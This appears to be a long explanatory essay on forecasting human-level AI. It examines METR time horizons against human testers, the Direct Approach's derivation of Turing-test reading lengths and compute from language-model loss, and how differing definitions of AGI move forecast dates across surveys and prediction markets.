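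For a Turing-style test, the counterpart is the length of conversation beyond which judges identify the machine more than half the time. The published results are barely enough for a guess. With judges from Prolific, Llama with the persona prompt won 65 percent of five-minute games and 56 percent of 15-minute games. A logistic curve through those two points crosses 50 percent at about 30 minutes. But a two-parameter curve always fits two points exactly, and these two come from separate experiments with different people, so the 30-minute figure is an illustration rather than an estimate.

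### Comparing AI with people at each length

Human testers also fail more often as tasks get longer. The curve fitted to METR's testers gives a success rate of 50 percent on 98-minute tasks, 22 percent on 16-hour tasks and about 3 percent on one-month tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore uses this human curve as the threshold instead of a fixed 50 or 80 percent.

If both curves are logistic, with slopes β and β_H and 50 percent horizons h and h_H, they cross where

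log₂ t = (β log₂ h − β_H log₂ h_H) / (β − β_H)

GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 137 minutes on METR's original tasks. Its success rate fell more steeply with task length than the human testers' did. GPT-5 was more reliable than the testers on tasks shorter than about 4.5 hours and less reliable on longer ones. At 4.5 hours, both succeeded about 36 percent of the time.

The post extrapolates both trends exponentially. The 50 percent horizon reaches one month in November 2030, while the human-relative horizon reaches one month in December 2026, almost four years earlier.

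The formula gave 444 billion minutes for Opus 4.5 because the model's slope (0.40) was so close to the human slope (0.38) that the denominator was almost zero. If people succeeded at 50 percent of 16-hour tasks instead of 22 percent, Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon would drop to 36 minutes.

The post's author replies that the date when AI overtakes people at every length is much steadier than the horizon of any one model. The estimated date was September 2026 with METR's testers as they were, December 2026 if people succeed at half of the 16-hour tasks, and April 2027 if they succeed at 80 percent. These dates come from a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The author chose it because the human-relative horizon becomes infinite as soon as the slopes match. But the statistical support for the curve depends heavily on which models are included in the fit, and the author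 advises caution about it.

The human curve is also doubtful because, as Ho points out, METR's testers had a financial incentive to guess quickly or give up on long tasks. Their failures are therefore weak evidence of what a committed employee would do. Extending the curve to 99 percent shrinks the 98-minute horizon by a factor of more than 4,000, which implies that skilled professionals are 99 percent reliable only on tasks that take about one second. Either METR's testers were a poor sample of careful human work, or a logistic curve fitted mostly to harder tasks can't be trusted at 99 percent, and probably both are true. The second problem applies equally to the 99 percent horizons of AI models.

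## Dates from a language model's prediction error

Extrapolating test scores requires results from the same test on many machines. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed a method that starts instead from a language model's error in predicting text, which falls fairly regularly as developers use more computation in training. They calculated how much text a judge would have to read to tell a model with a given error from a human writer, and how much training computation a model would need to go undetected for a chosen length of text.

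The Direct Approach was meant to forecast transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. But it calculates the result of a Turing-style test in which the judge reads and asks no questions.

### Prediction error and its floor

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, the model gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave probability p to the token that comes next, its error on that token is −ln p. The average error over a large body of text is the cross-entropy loss, measured in nats per token.

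The loss can't fall to zero, because people are not fully predictable. After "She opened the", a writer might put "door", "letter" or many other words. Even a model that assigned every continuation its true probability would have an average loss equal to the entropy of human text, which *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) describes as the lower bound.

DeepMind researchers estimated this floor at 1.69 nats per token in their 2022 Chinchilla study. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, used their results to estimate that GPT-4's loss was 0.14 nats above the floor. At these losses, a perfect predictor would give the actual next token a geometric average probability of about 18 percent, and GPT-4 would give it about 16 percent.

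The gap of 0.14 is also the average evidence a judge gets from each token. If a person wrote the text, each token multiplies the odds in favour of a human author by e^0.14, or about 1.15, on average. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020) had already linked loss to detection in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, showing that the best possible detector's chance of missing machine-written text falls exponentially with its length, at a rate equal to the gap.

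The loss measures the evidence per token only when a person wrote the text. For machine-written text, the evidence per token is a slightly different quantity, but Liu assumes the two are about equal once the machine is close to human.

### A judge who reads until sure

Barnett and Besiroglu imagine an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely a person and the model are to write any given text. The judge starts with even odds on which of them wrote the text, updates those odds after each token, and stops once sure enough of the answer. Statisticians call this procedure a sequential probability ratio test.

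A judge who needs to be γ sure stops when the log-odds reach ln(γ/(1 − γ)) in either direction, which at 90 percent means odds of 9 to 1. The judge is right a fraction γ of the time, so the final log-odds in favour of the truth average (2γ − 1) ln(γ/(1 − γ)). Each token adds the gap on average, so the average number of tokens is this value divided by the gap.

Real judges need more text than this. Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the length by a slowdown factor s, the number of times more text a human judge needs than the ideal one:

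average reading length = s (2γ − 1) ln(γ/(1 − γ)) / gap

With GPT-4's gap, an ideal judge would need about 13 tokens to become 90 percent sure, and a judge with a slowdown factor of 10 would need about 130.

A model's k-performance is the average amount of output a judge needs to see before reliably telling the model from a human. The measure also applies outside prose. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a chess program that a grandmaster can tell from another grandmaster only after seeing 250 moves on average. Most games are shorter than that, so the program is hard to identify in any one game and probably plays about as well as a grandmaster. They summarise this inference as "indistinguishability implies competence".

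### From reading length to training compute

The last step is a scaling law, an equation fitted to many training runs that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. If developers divide their computation between the two in the best way, Liu's version of the Chinchilla law gives

gap = 1070 / C^0.154

where C is the training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵.

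Reading length is inversely proportional to the gap, so it grows with compute C as C^0.154. Doubling the reading length takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90, times as much compute, and increasing it tenfold takes about 3 million times as much. The relationship is a straight line only on logarithmic axes, although Barnett and Besiroglu call it linear.

Converting compute into years requires a growth rate. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that the compute of the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, as it did from 2010 to 2022, and that better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective every year. Effective compute, which combines both, therefore grows 14-fold a year, and a 90-fold increase takes 1.7 years.

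Much of that growth comes from rising spending on training runs. If that spending stopped growing, cheaper hardware (a factor of 1.4 a year) and better algorithms would together still raise effective compute 3.9-fold a year, and the 90-fold increase would take 3.3 years.

### Why a surer judge brings the date forward

In the Direct Approach, the percentage is how sure the judge must be before identifying the machine. Raising it from 90 to 99 percent therefore makes the test easier for the machine, whereas raising a required success rate would make it harder.

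A judge who needs 99 percent certainty must read 2.56 times as much as one who needs 90 percent. Against the stricter judge, a model can therefore go undetected over the same amount of text with a gap 2.56 times as large, which takes about 1/450 of the compute. The table shows the effect of other certainty levels, with reading lengths that assume a slowdown factor of 10.

| Certainty the judge needs | Average tokens read, GPT-4 | Compute for a fixed length, compared with 90% | Date shift at 14-fold growth | Date shift at 3.9-fold growth |
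|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 61 | 130 times more | 1.8 years later | 3.6 years later |
| 90% | 129 | the same | none | none |
| 99% | 332 | 450 times less | 2.3 years earlier | 4.5 years earlier |
| 99.9% | 508 | 7,100 times less | 3.4 years earlier | 6.5 years earlier |

At 50 percent, the judge would be sure enough before reading a word, and no amount of compute would save the machine.

Requiring the judge to remain undecided in a higher percentage of readings gives a later date. K-performance is an average, and the judge decides much sooner in some readings than in others. If the evidence adds up like a random walk with normally distributed steps, a judge who needs 90 percent certainty is still undecided at the average length in only 37 percent of readings. A forecaster might instead require the judge to be undecided at the end of a text of fixed length in 50, 80 or 99 percent of readings.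 Going from 50 to 80 percent takes about 60 times as much compute, and going from 50 to 99 percent takes about 33,000 times as much. If compute grows 14-fold a year, those increases delay the date by 1.6 and 3.9 years.

A forecast of when a model will pass the test "at 99 percent" over the length of a scientific paper could be a few years earlier than the ordinary forecast if the number describes the judge's certainty, or a few years later if it describes the model's reliability.

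### The slowdown factor

Barnett and Besiroglu had no measurement of how many times slower people are than an ideal judge, so they averaged their colleagues' guesses. The resulting distribution had a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th percentile of about 290. Epoch AI, where Barnett worked, used a median of 53 in a later version and called this perhaps the most subjective number in the model.

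They proposed an experiment to measure it. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and signal when they were 90 percent sure whether a person or a model had written it. They would earn rewards for speed and for being right about 90 percent of the time. The experimenters would then compare the number of words the volunteers needed with the number an ideal judge would need.

Liu points out that nobody can calculate exactly how likely a person is to write a particular sentence, especially one that appears nowhere in the collected texts. Liu suggests having people tell two language models apart instead, or one model at two settings, because the experimenters could then calculate both probabilities.

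Liu also estimated the slowdown factor from "Human or Not?", the two-minute chat game run by Jannai and colleagues. Each side typed about 30 to 50 tokens, and players guessed correctly 60 to 70 percent of the time. Liu converted those success rates directly into log-odds of 0.41 to 0.85, or about 0.01 to 0.03 nats per token. An ideal judge would get 0.14 nats per token from GPT-4, so Liu put the slowdown factor between 5 and 14.

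Liu's estimate of the slowdown factor is probably too low because it leaves out the factor 2γ − 1. The omission matters little when judges are 99 percent certain, but a lot when they do barely better than guessing. If we treat the players as judges who stopped on reaching 60 or 70 percent certainty, the full formula gives a slowdown factor of 12 to 84, a range that includes Epoch AI's median.

Neither range is a real measurement. Players could ask questions, and the game stopped them after two minutes even if they were unsure. The game also used several models, and only GPT-4 had a usable compute estimate.

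### Two hundred years of world output

Liu used the method to argue that scaling up GPT-4 alone would not produce AGI. Assuming a slowdown factor of 10 and a judge who stops at odds of 10 to 1, Liu estimated that GPT-4 could write about 170 tokens, or 150 words, before the judge stopped. A typical scientific paper has about 4,000 words, 27 times as many, so a model that could write a whole paper before the judge stopped would need about 2 billion times GPT-4's compute.

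Liu assumed that GPT-4 cost $10 million to train. Two billion times that is $20 quadrillion, about 200 years of world GDP. Even if the world economy grew by 2 percent a year and half its output went to the project, the project would not finish until 2133. Liu concluded that the first AGI would need something more, such as better data or a better architecture.

The 2 billion-fold increase in compute would cost 200 years of world output if the price of computation and the quality of algorithms stayed fixed, as the calculation assumes. At Gundlach and colleagues' growth rates, effective compute would increase that much in about eight years, by around 2031. Over that time, algorithms would become about 4,000 times more efficient, hardware would become about 15 times cheaper per operation, and spending on the largest run would rise from $10 million to about $300 billion.

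The optimistic version relies on eight more years of exponential growth in three things at once, and on Liu's low figure for GPT-4's cost. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run of 2023 cost $61 million. From that starting point, the final run would cost about $1.8 trillion, which is near the most that Epoch AI thought anyone might spend, about 1.5 percent of world output.

### How wide the range of dates is

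A forecaster also has to decide how long a text the model must produce without being identified. Barnett and Besiroglu's distribution for this length has its 15th percentile at about 3,100 tokens, roughly a short scientific paper, and its 85th at about 142,000, roughly a book. The table gives results in FLOP for those two lengths and a middle value, each combined with three slowdown factors. It uses Liu's scaling law and assumes a judge who needs 90 percent certainty.

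| Required length | Slowdown factor 10 | Slowdown factor 53 | Slowdown factor 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,100 tokens | 2 × 10³⁴ | 4 × 10²⁹ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 21,000 tokens | 5 × 10³⁹ | 9 × 10³⁴ | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| 142,000 tokens | 10⁴⁵ | 2 × 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10³⁵ |

The largest entry is more than 10²⁰ times the smallest. The smallest is less than GPT-4's compute, so with those values GPT-4 should already have been able to write a short paper that an expert couldn't identify as AI-written. To handle such cases, Barnett and Besiroglu lowered the probability of compute levels close to those that developers had already reached without producing transformative AI.

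With the middle values, 14-fold growth from GPT-4's release in March 2023 reaches the required compute in 2031, or in 2029 if the judge has to be 99 percent sure. Both dates assume that growth stays constant. In Epoch AI's fuller model, the growth of spending slows as training runs take up more of world output, and there is a limit to how much algorithms can improve.

Epoch AI's published results give a median of 2029 for transformative AI, with a 57 percent chance by 2030 and 85 percent by 2050. Other versions gave later dates. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* records a median of 2036 and a 70 percent chance by 2050. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, from May 2024, reports a median of 2033 and shows how it moves when the inputs change:

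- Making the required length ten times as long moves the median to 2057.
- Narrowing the slowdown factor's 80 percent range from about 7 to 433 down to 5 to 100 moves it to 2039.
- Setting that range to 2 to 5, for very good judges, moves it to 2076.

At constant 14-fold growth, a tenfold increase in length would delay the date by less than six years. In Epoch AI's model, the same increase delays the median date by 24 years, because the extra compute has to come after growth has slowed. Using today's growth rate to convert a change of threshold into years can therefore badly understate the delay when the target is far away.

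Barnett introduced the method in a LessWrong post, *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, and described the method as very speculative. Barnett thought it would most likely be useless for forecasting transformative AI, though still better than the existing models.

The method makes predictions that people could test now. If effective compute has kept growing 14-fold a year since GPT-4, judges with a slowdown factor of 53 should need about 3,200 tokens to tell the best models at the end of 2026 from humans, and judges with a factor of 10 should need about 600.

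### Upper bounds and Turing-style tests

A machine can be as capable as a person without writing or acting like one. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a program that plays Go very well in a recognisably inhuman style. Being indistinguishable from an expert is enough to show competence but isn't necessary for it, so the method gives an upper bound on the compute that competence requires. In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Sempere liked the approach but wanted the paper to state more prominently that it gives an upper bound. Sempere described the result as a forecast of an upper bound that holds only if the scaling laws continue and the other assumptions are sound.

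Epoch AI later adjusted for this by placing each estimate 5/7 of the way from 10²⁵ FLOP to its original value on a logarithmic scale, a fraction based on judgment. This lowers a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP to about 10³², which is reached 2.5 years earlier at 14-fold annual growth.

The upper bound applies to competence, not to passing a Turing-style test, because a judge in such a test can ask questions instead of waiting for revealing text to appear. Gundlach and colleagues note that judges would need fewer tokens if they concentrated on specialised knowledge. An interrogator could therefore identify a model that a passive reader had failed to identify from a much longer text, which would make the real date later than the calculated one.

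The date could also be earlier, because fooling people doesn't require matching human text statistically. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without further training. The Direct Approach doesn't account for such an effect, because it estimates how convincing a model is from its training compute.

### Whether the floor means human level

A reader of Barnett's post objected that the floor in the scaling law is just the lowest loss that one kind of model could reach with one kind of training data, and may be unrelated to human ability. Barnett agreed that a real model might never reach the entropy of English, partly because it can only take in a limited amount of text at once, but argued that a sufficiently flexible family of models would approach it.

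The same reader pointed out that people are probably much worse than any GPT model at predicting the next token. Barnett replied that this doesn't matter, because the method depends on whether people can tell long texts apart, not on how well they predict them. That seems right, since a person can recognise a fake letter from a friend without being able to guess the friend's next word.

Uncertainty about the floor's value is a more serious problem. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) explains that nobody can tell from a model's loss alone how much of it is the unavoidable entropy of language and how much is the model's error. Researchers have to infer the floor by extending a fitted curve far beyond the data. Liu converted DeepMind's value to 0.54 bits per character, while most other estimates for English are around 0.8. Liu suspects that differences in how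 the text was split into tokens explain much of the disagreement.

According to Convergence Analysis, Epoch AI's researchers tried to reproduce DeepMind's curve in 2024 and found that it didn't fit the data. Their own fit put the floor at 1.82 instead of 1.69. The difference of 0.13 is almost as large as GPT-4's estimated gap of 0.14. With the new values, that gap shrinks to about 0.08, so every judge would need nearly twice as much text to tell the same model's writing from a human's.

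The new curve is also steeper. Doubling the reading length takes about 47 times as much compute, instead of 90 times, and the compute saving from a 99 percent judge falls from 450-fold to about 190-fold. Convergence Analysis put both sets of values into an older version of Epoch AI's model, and the median date moved from 2054 with the old values to 2044 with the new ones.

Even a correct floor would apply only to the text used to measure it, which for DeepMind was mostly internet text. Another reader wondered whether training on more text unrelated to science could lower the average loss without making a model a better scientist. Others pointed out that a new discovery is by definition unlike earlier papers, and that most science requires experiments. Barnett accepted much of this and said that the aim was to predict when models would reason reliably over long stretches of text, and that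 a large effect on science might come later.

### Judges who make mistakes

Sempere found the slowdown factor irritating, because a judge who knew about it could correct for it. A worse problem is that it implies judges are far more underconfident than real people are. If a judge with a slowdown factor of 10 reports odds of 9 to 1, the evidence in the text supports odds of 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. Such a judge would almost never be wrong while claiming to be only 90 percent sure.

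Barnett and Besiroglu offer another interpretation that avoids this, in which a judge notices only one-tenth of the evidence but weighs that part correctly. This judge would be right 90 percent of the time when 90 percent sure, and couldn't decide faster without learning to notice more. Sempere suspects that people also mistake evidence for one side as evidence for the other. Some of Jones and Bergen's judges did this when they took ELIZA's rudeness as a sign that it was a person.

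Sempere's objection about rare giveaways has larger consequences for thresholds. The formula assumes that evidence arrives in small amounts and that the judge stops just after reaching the required certainty. But a model might write perfectly for thousands of tokens and then make one mistake that no person would make. That mistake would push a judge's certainty past 90 and 99 percent at once, so a judge who requires 90 percent and one who requires 99 percent would stop at the same place. Requiring more certainty would then no longer help the machine, and the 450-fold reduction would disappear.

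Barnett and Besiroglu also treat language as a stationary, ergodic process, which roughly means that any long enough sample has the same statistics as any other. They admit this isn't strictly true, since a word can depend on something much earlier in the text. One commenter thought the assumption probably makes the dates too early, because it ignores how much a text depends on events the model had no data on.

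### Training that no longer copies people

The Direct Approach assumes that developers improve their models by making them better at predicting human text. Developers still do this in pretraining, the first and longest stage, but they now add a good deal of other training. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes companies that build environments in which models practice using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. Reinforcement learning in such environments rewards models for getting a result, whether or not a person would have written the same thing.

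Gundlach and colleagues use Barnett and Besiroglu's mathematics to calculate how many tokens an ideal observer needs to tell which of two models predicts human text better. They argue that this number grows as the models approach the floor, so a much larger training budget eventually gives little advantage. But they are uncertain whether their conclusions hold for models that train on their own output or by reinforcement learning, because such training changes what the models learn as well as how well they learn it.

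But pretraining still matters. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* expected training compute to increase substantially in 2026, probably mostly for pretraining, with large returns. Scaling laws may therefore still predict a newly pretrained model's loss quite well. Sarma and colleagues see the step from loss to general intelligence as the weak point, because it is unclear how the two are related.

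The new training methods strengthen the case for treating the calculated date as an upper bound on when a model becomes competent at a job, because it can learn to do the job without first learning to imitate the people who do it. The methods could either delay or hasten successful imitation. Training a model to solve problems may make its writing easier to recognise, while rewarding it for convincing judges could make it pass sooner than predicted from its loss on human text.

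## How far published dates differ by definition

Two forecasts of human-level AI can be decades apart because the forecasters disagree about progress or because they define human-level AI differently. We can estimate how much the definition matters by comparing the dates that the same group or platform gave for two definitions at about the same time.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known case is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023, the group surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 1,714 of them estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. The averaged forecasts gave a 50 percent chance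 by 2047 for every task and by 2116 for every occupation.

The date for machines beating people at every task is 69 years earlier than the date for machines being able to do every job, even though the first definition sounds harder to meet. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that meet the first definition should also meet the second.

In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than 60 years between answers to the task question and answers to the question about all occupations. They say they don't know what causes it, but point to two differences in how they asked. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher would be automated, and then had to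 think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. This may well have led them to give later dates.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander draws a harsher conclusion from the 2016 medians, which he gives as 2061 and 2138. He thinks many respondents had never considered the question in these terms and made up an answer on the spot, so a small change in wording could change their answers a lot.

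The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, while the other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For the task question, the 50 percent point was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second. Respondents were assigned to the groups at random, so the form of the question probably accounts for most of that difference.

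These dates are now mostly of historical interest. The forecast for when AI could do every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, with no change in the definition. The 2022 respondents did not expect AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, but the judges Alexander cites agreed that a program had reached that standard in 2019. The surveys still show that wording can move a date by decades even when the event is nearly the same.

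### Two dates from one panel in 2026

A newer comparison comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have good records on shorter-term questions. Its definition of AGI requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system also can't cost more than five times as much as human labour.

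The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from April and May 2026, when the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The same panel also forecast a narrower event, an AI with an 80 percent success rate on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The experts' median for this event was 2030, 20 years before their AGI date, and the superforecasters' was 2028, 19 years before theirs.

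The true gap is probably larger, because the AGI dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80 percent chance. An overall chance of 50 percent therefore requires a conditional chance of 62.5 percent. The experts' conditional forecast was 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, so it reaches 62.5 percent in about 2057. That puts the two events about 27 years apart, though this figure is rough because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.

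We can't say how much of this difference comes from any one threshold. The AGI definition covers far more kinds of work, and AGI counts as having arrived only when more than half the panelists agree that it exists. The date for eight-hour tasks also looks late. While the survey was open, METR measured an 80 percent time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. At a doubling time of four to seven months, that horizon would reach eight hours in less than a year.

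One widely repeated LEAP figure can't go into this comparison because it isn't the probability of a scenario. The figure, 23 percent, is the share of panelists expected to choose "rapid" progress as the best description of 2030, with AI that outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cancer cures. *Introducing LEAP* reports it as the average expert's probability of that scenario, which would be surprising from a panel that gives AGI only about a 20 percent chance by 2039. A commenter on the announcement objected that it had misreported the result.

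### Weak and strong AGI on Metaculus

Metaculus has two popular questions about general AI, a weak version, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), and a strong version, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The weak definition, as Alexander describes it, requires an AI to pass the SAT (a US college admissions test), work out what ambiguous sentences mean and play video games. The strong one requires expert knowledge of every subject, enough programming skill to pass a job interview and the ability to build a Lego set.

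Both questions also include a Turing-style test. The weak question uses the standard for the silver award in the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest. The strong question requires the machine to "reliably" pass a two-hour adversarial test in which people can send images and audio as well as text.

The table shows the median dates at four points in time. The October 2022 values come from a write-up by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, and the March 2026 value comes from a copy of the page at Longterm Wiki.

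| | October 2022 | February 2025 | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | 2028 | 2026 | August 2027 | |
| Strong AGI | 2040 | April 2030 | October 2033 | September 2032 |
| Gap | 12 years | about 4 years | 6 years | |

Alexander noticed in the earlier data that the two dates more or less moved together, and inferred that they reflected AI progress in general rather than the particular tasks on each list. They have kept moving in the same direction, but by different amounts. Between February and October 2025, the weak AGI date moved back by about a year and the strong one by three and a half. Adding a fixed number of years to the weak date to estimate the strong one would therefore soon have given the wrong result.

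The changes over time are also large compared with the gap between definitions. Between 2022 and 2025, the forecast date under the strong definition moved 10 years earlier, and it later moved back 3.5 years, though the definition stayed the same. New evidence presumably explains much of this movement, and changes in who was forecasting may explain some of it.

Manifold's market *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the same criteria as the strong question. In April 2026 it showed an expected date of 2036, about four years later than the Metaculus date from March, but Manifold's figure is an average and Metaculus's is a median. In late October 2025, the strong question's forecast had a median of June 2033, and its middle half ran from October 2028 to June 2045, according to a copy of the weak question's page (Anthony 2020). The average of such a lopsided forecast is well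 after its median, so the two sites may not disagree.

### Other Turing-style questions on Metaculus

In October 2025, the median forecast among 175 forecasters was that AI would pass the long, informed, adversarial Turing test on 10 May 2029. That is about four and a half years before the strong AGI date on Barnett's question page that month. A later date for strong AGI makes sense because it requires passing a two-hour adversarial test and having several other abilities.

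Forecasters gave the Kurzweil–Kapor bet a higher chance of being passed before 2030 than the long test, although the bet's pass rules alone make it look harder. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) stood at 85 percent in September 2025. On the same page, the long test had a median of April 2029 and an upper quartile of December 2033, which implies a 50 to 60 percent chance before 2030. A perfect imitator would often fail a single trial of the bet but would nearly always pass the long test with five judges and five confederates.

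One possible explanation is that the two questions attracted different forecasters, 524 for the bet and 174 for the long test. Another is that the bet has a committee and a deadline, and Kurzweil can call for extra sessions, while somebody would have to organise the long test and recruit experts for it. A forecast of when a machine *will* pass depends partly on whether anyone runs the test, which can matter more than the threshold.

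A third Metaculus question concerned the number of years between a silver-standard pass and AGI. In October 2025 the median was 1.33 years, from 41 forecasters. The weak and strong dates suggest a gap of six years or more, because an AI that meets the weak definition has already passed at the silver standard. The difference between two medians isn't exactly the median gap, but that is unlikely to explain the difference between six years and 1.33. Either these 41 people were much more optimistic than the roughly 1,800 on the strong question, or they had an easier kind of AGI in mind.

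Metaculus also gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Its strong AGI forecast from that autumn implies a chance of roughly 65 percent by then. Someone could honestly report either number as Metaculus's forecast for human-level AI by 2040.

### Turing-style tests inside definitions of AGI

Other forecasters have also used a two-hour adversarial Turing test as part of a definition of advanced AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who worked in teams and tried to persuade one another. One question asked for the date of the first "advanced AI", a single system that could do four things:

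- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test
- answer questions across many fields of expertise
- solve interview-level programming problems
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in at most 100 hours of play

Hadshar gives a median of 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the experts. Only 32 to 34 superforecasters and 23 or 24 experts answered.

The tournament also asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 20.5 percent chance by 2050 and 74.8 percent by 2100. A straight line between those points reaches 50 percent around 2077, 17 years after their date for advanced AI. The same calculation for the experts gives about 2056, 10 years after their own date for advanced AI.

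Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, used a harder test. To count as AGI, a system has to pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5 percent who can consult experts on various topics. In January 2023 the group forecast a 31 percent chance of AGI by 2030, 63 percent by 2050 and 81 percent by 2100, which puts the median at about 2042.

Samotsvety's date is 18 years before the superforecasters' date for advanced AI, even though its test uses a much stronger human opponent. The definitions aren't strictly comparable, because the tournament's also included programming and Atari. But a tougher Turing test should lead to a later date, so Samotsvety's earlier one probably reflects a real disagreement about progress.

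### Passing the test and changing the economy

A common objection to these definitions is that an AI could transform the economy even if judges could still tell it from a person. An AI could also pass the test with little economic effect, for example because it costs too much to run or because regulators restrict it.

The tournament's follow-up survey was meant to separate ability from economic effect. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Its definition of transformative AI required world output in some year to exceed the previous record by more than 15 percent.

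| Group | AGI by 2070 | Transformative AI by 2070 | Growth above 15% by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 13% | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 25% | 16% | 10% |
| Experts on AI | 20% | 15% | 5% |

The superforecasters thought AGI was more than three times as likely as the growth, so many of them could imagine AI replacing human labour without growth on that scale. The AI experts gave the two much closer probabilities. The gap between forecasts under two definitions therefore depends partly on how a forecaster expects AI to affect the economy.

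The last column describes the same growth as the middle column but allows 30 more years for it, so its probabilities should be at least as high. They were lower in every group, even though nearly the same people answered both questions in the same survey. The questions differed only in the deadline and the label "transformative AI". Small gaps between definitions in data like these therefore don't mean much.

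### Ninety-nine percent of remote jobs

In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 written discussion that Habryka moderated, three people estimated when AI would be able to replace 99 percent of the fully remote jobs that existed at the time. The median estimate was 4 years for Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, 13 for Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, and 40 for Ege Erdil of Epoch AI. They used the same definition, so the 36-year gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil comes from a disagreement about progress.

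They also forecast when humanity or its descendants would use 1,000 times as much energy. Erdil's median was 2177, about 114 years after his date for remote jobs. Kokotajlo's was only about four years after his own date for remote jobs, according to a commenter who read it from the graph.

In a discussion with Cotra, Erdil expected AI to meet some definitions of AGI before others, so that it could pass a Turing test in casual conversation but couldn't do an ordinary job. Cotra was sympathetic to this view but expected AI to meet every plausible definition within a few years, because progress would be so fast. If she is right, arguments about the definition matter much less than they seem to. I don't think the forecasts can settle this, because it depends on how much AI speeds up its own development.

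None of the three gave a separate date for 90 or 95 percent, so their forecasts don't show how many years the last few percent would add. They came closest when they discussed rare failures. Cotra compared the problem to self-driving cars, whose vision systems had seemed good enough 5 to 10 years earlier except in unusual or adversarial situations. It took bigger models and a lot of tinkering before the cars started to be viable. Cotra also expected AI trained for particular jobs to have "awkward gaps", and Erdil expected bizarre failures to persist.

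Kokotajlo replied that AI systems don't have to avoid every error if they can notice and recover from enough of them. Cotra agreed and said the question was whether that would take more than four years.

A commenter argued that an AI would miss the 99 percent threshold if it couldn't handle software projects that take a skilled person a week. Such projects may be less than 1 percent of remote work, but in the commenter's view, jobs that need at least that much ability make up more than 1 percent. Kokotajlo also pointed out that the forecast was about jobs that AI *could* do, and he expected the actual replacement of workers to take longer.

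Later events have favoured the shorter forecasts but have not settled the dispute. Erdil had guessed that AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, and that individual AI companies might earn $30 billion a year in ten years. By early 2025, a commenter expected the gold medal that year and the revenue around 2026. Cotra had by then moved her dates substantially earlier, because AI had improved almost twice as fast as expected at tasks that take a few hours.

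Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found, however, that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives these forecasters' median date for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task as 2030. That is 17 years before the LEAP superforecasters' date for AGI, although "every cognitive task" sounds at least as demanding. Most of that gap probably reflects disagreement, or a difference in who chooses to answer such surveys.

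### The AI Futures Project's milestones

Kokotajlo now works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. Its members define several milestones and repeatedly forecast when each will be reached. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

As METR noted in its January post, changing a single parameter in the group's model can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. The parameter controls how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. Both dates use the same definition, so the entire 22-year difference comes from uncertainty about how progress will continue.

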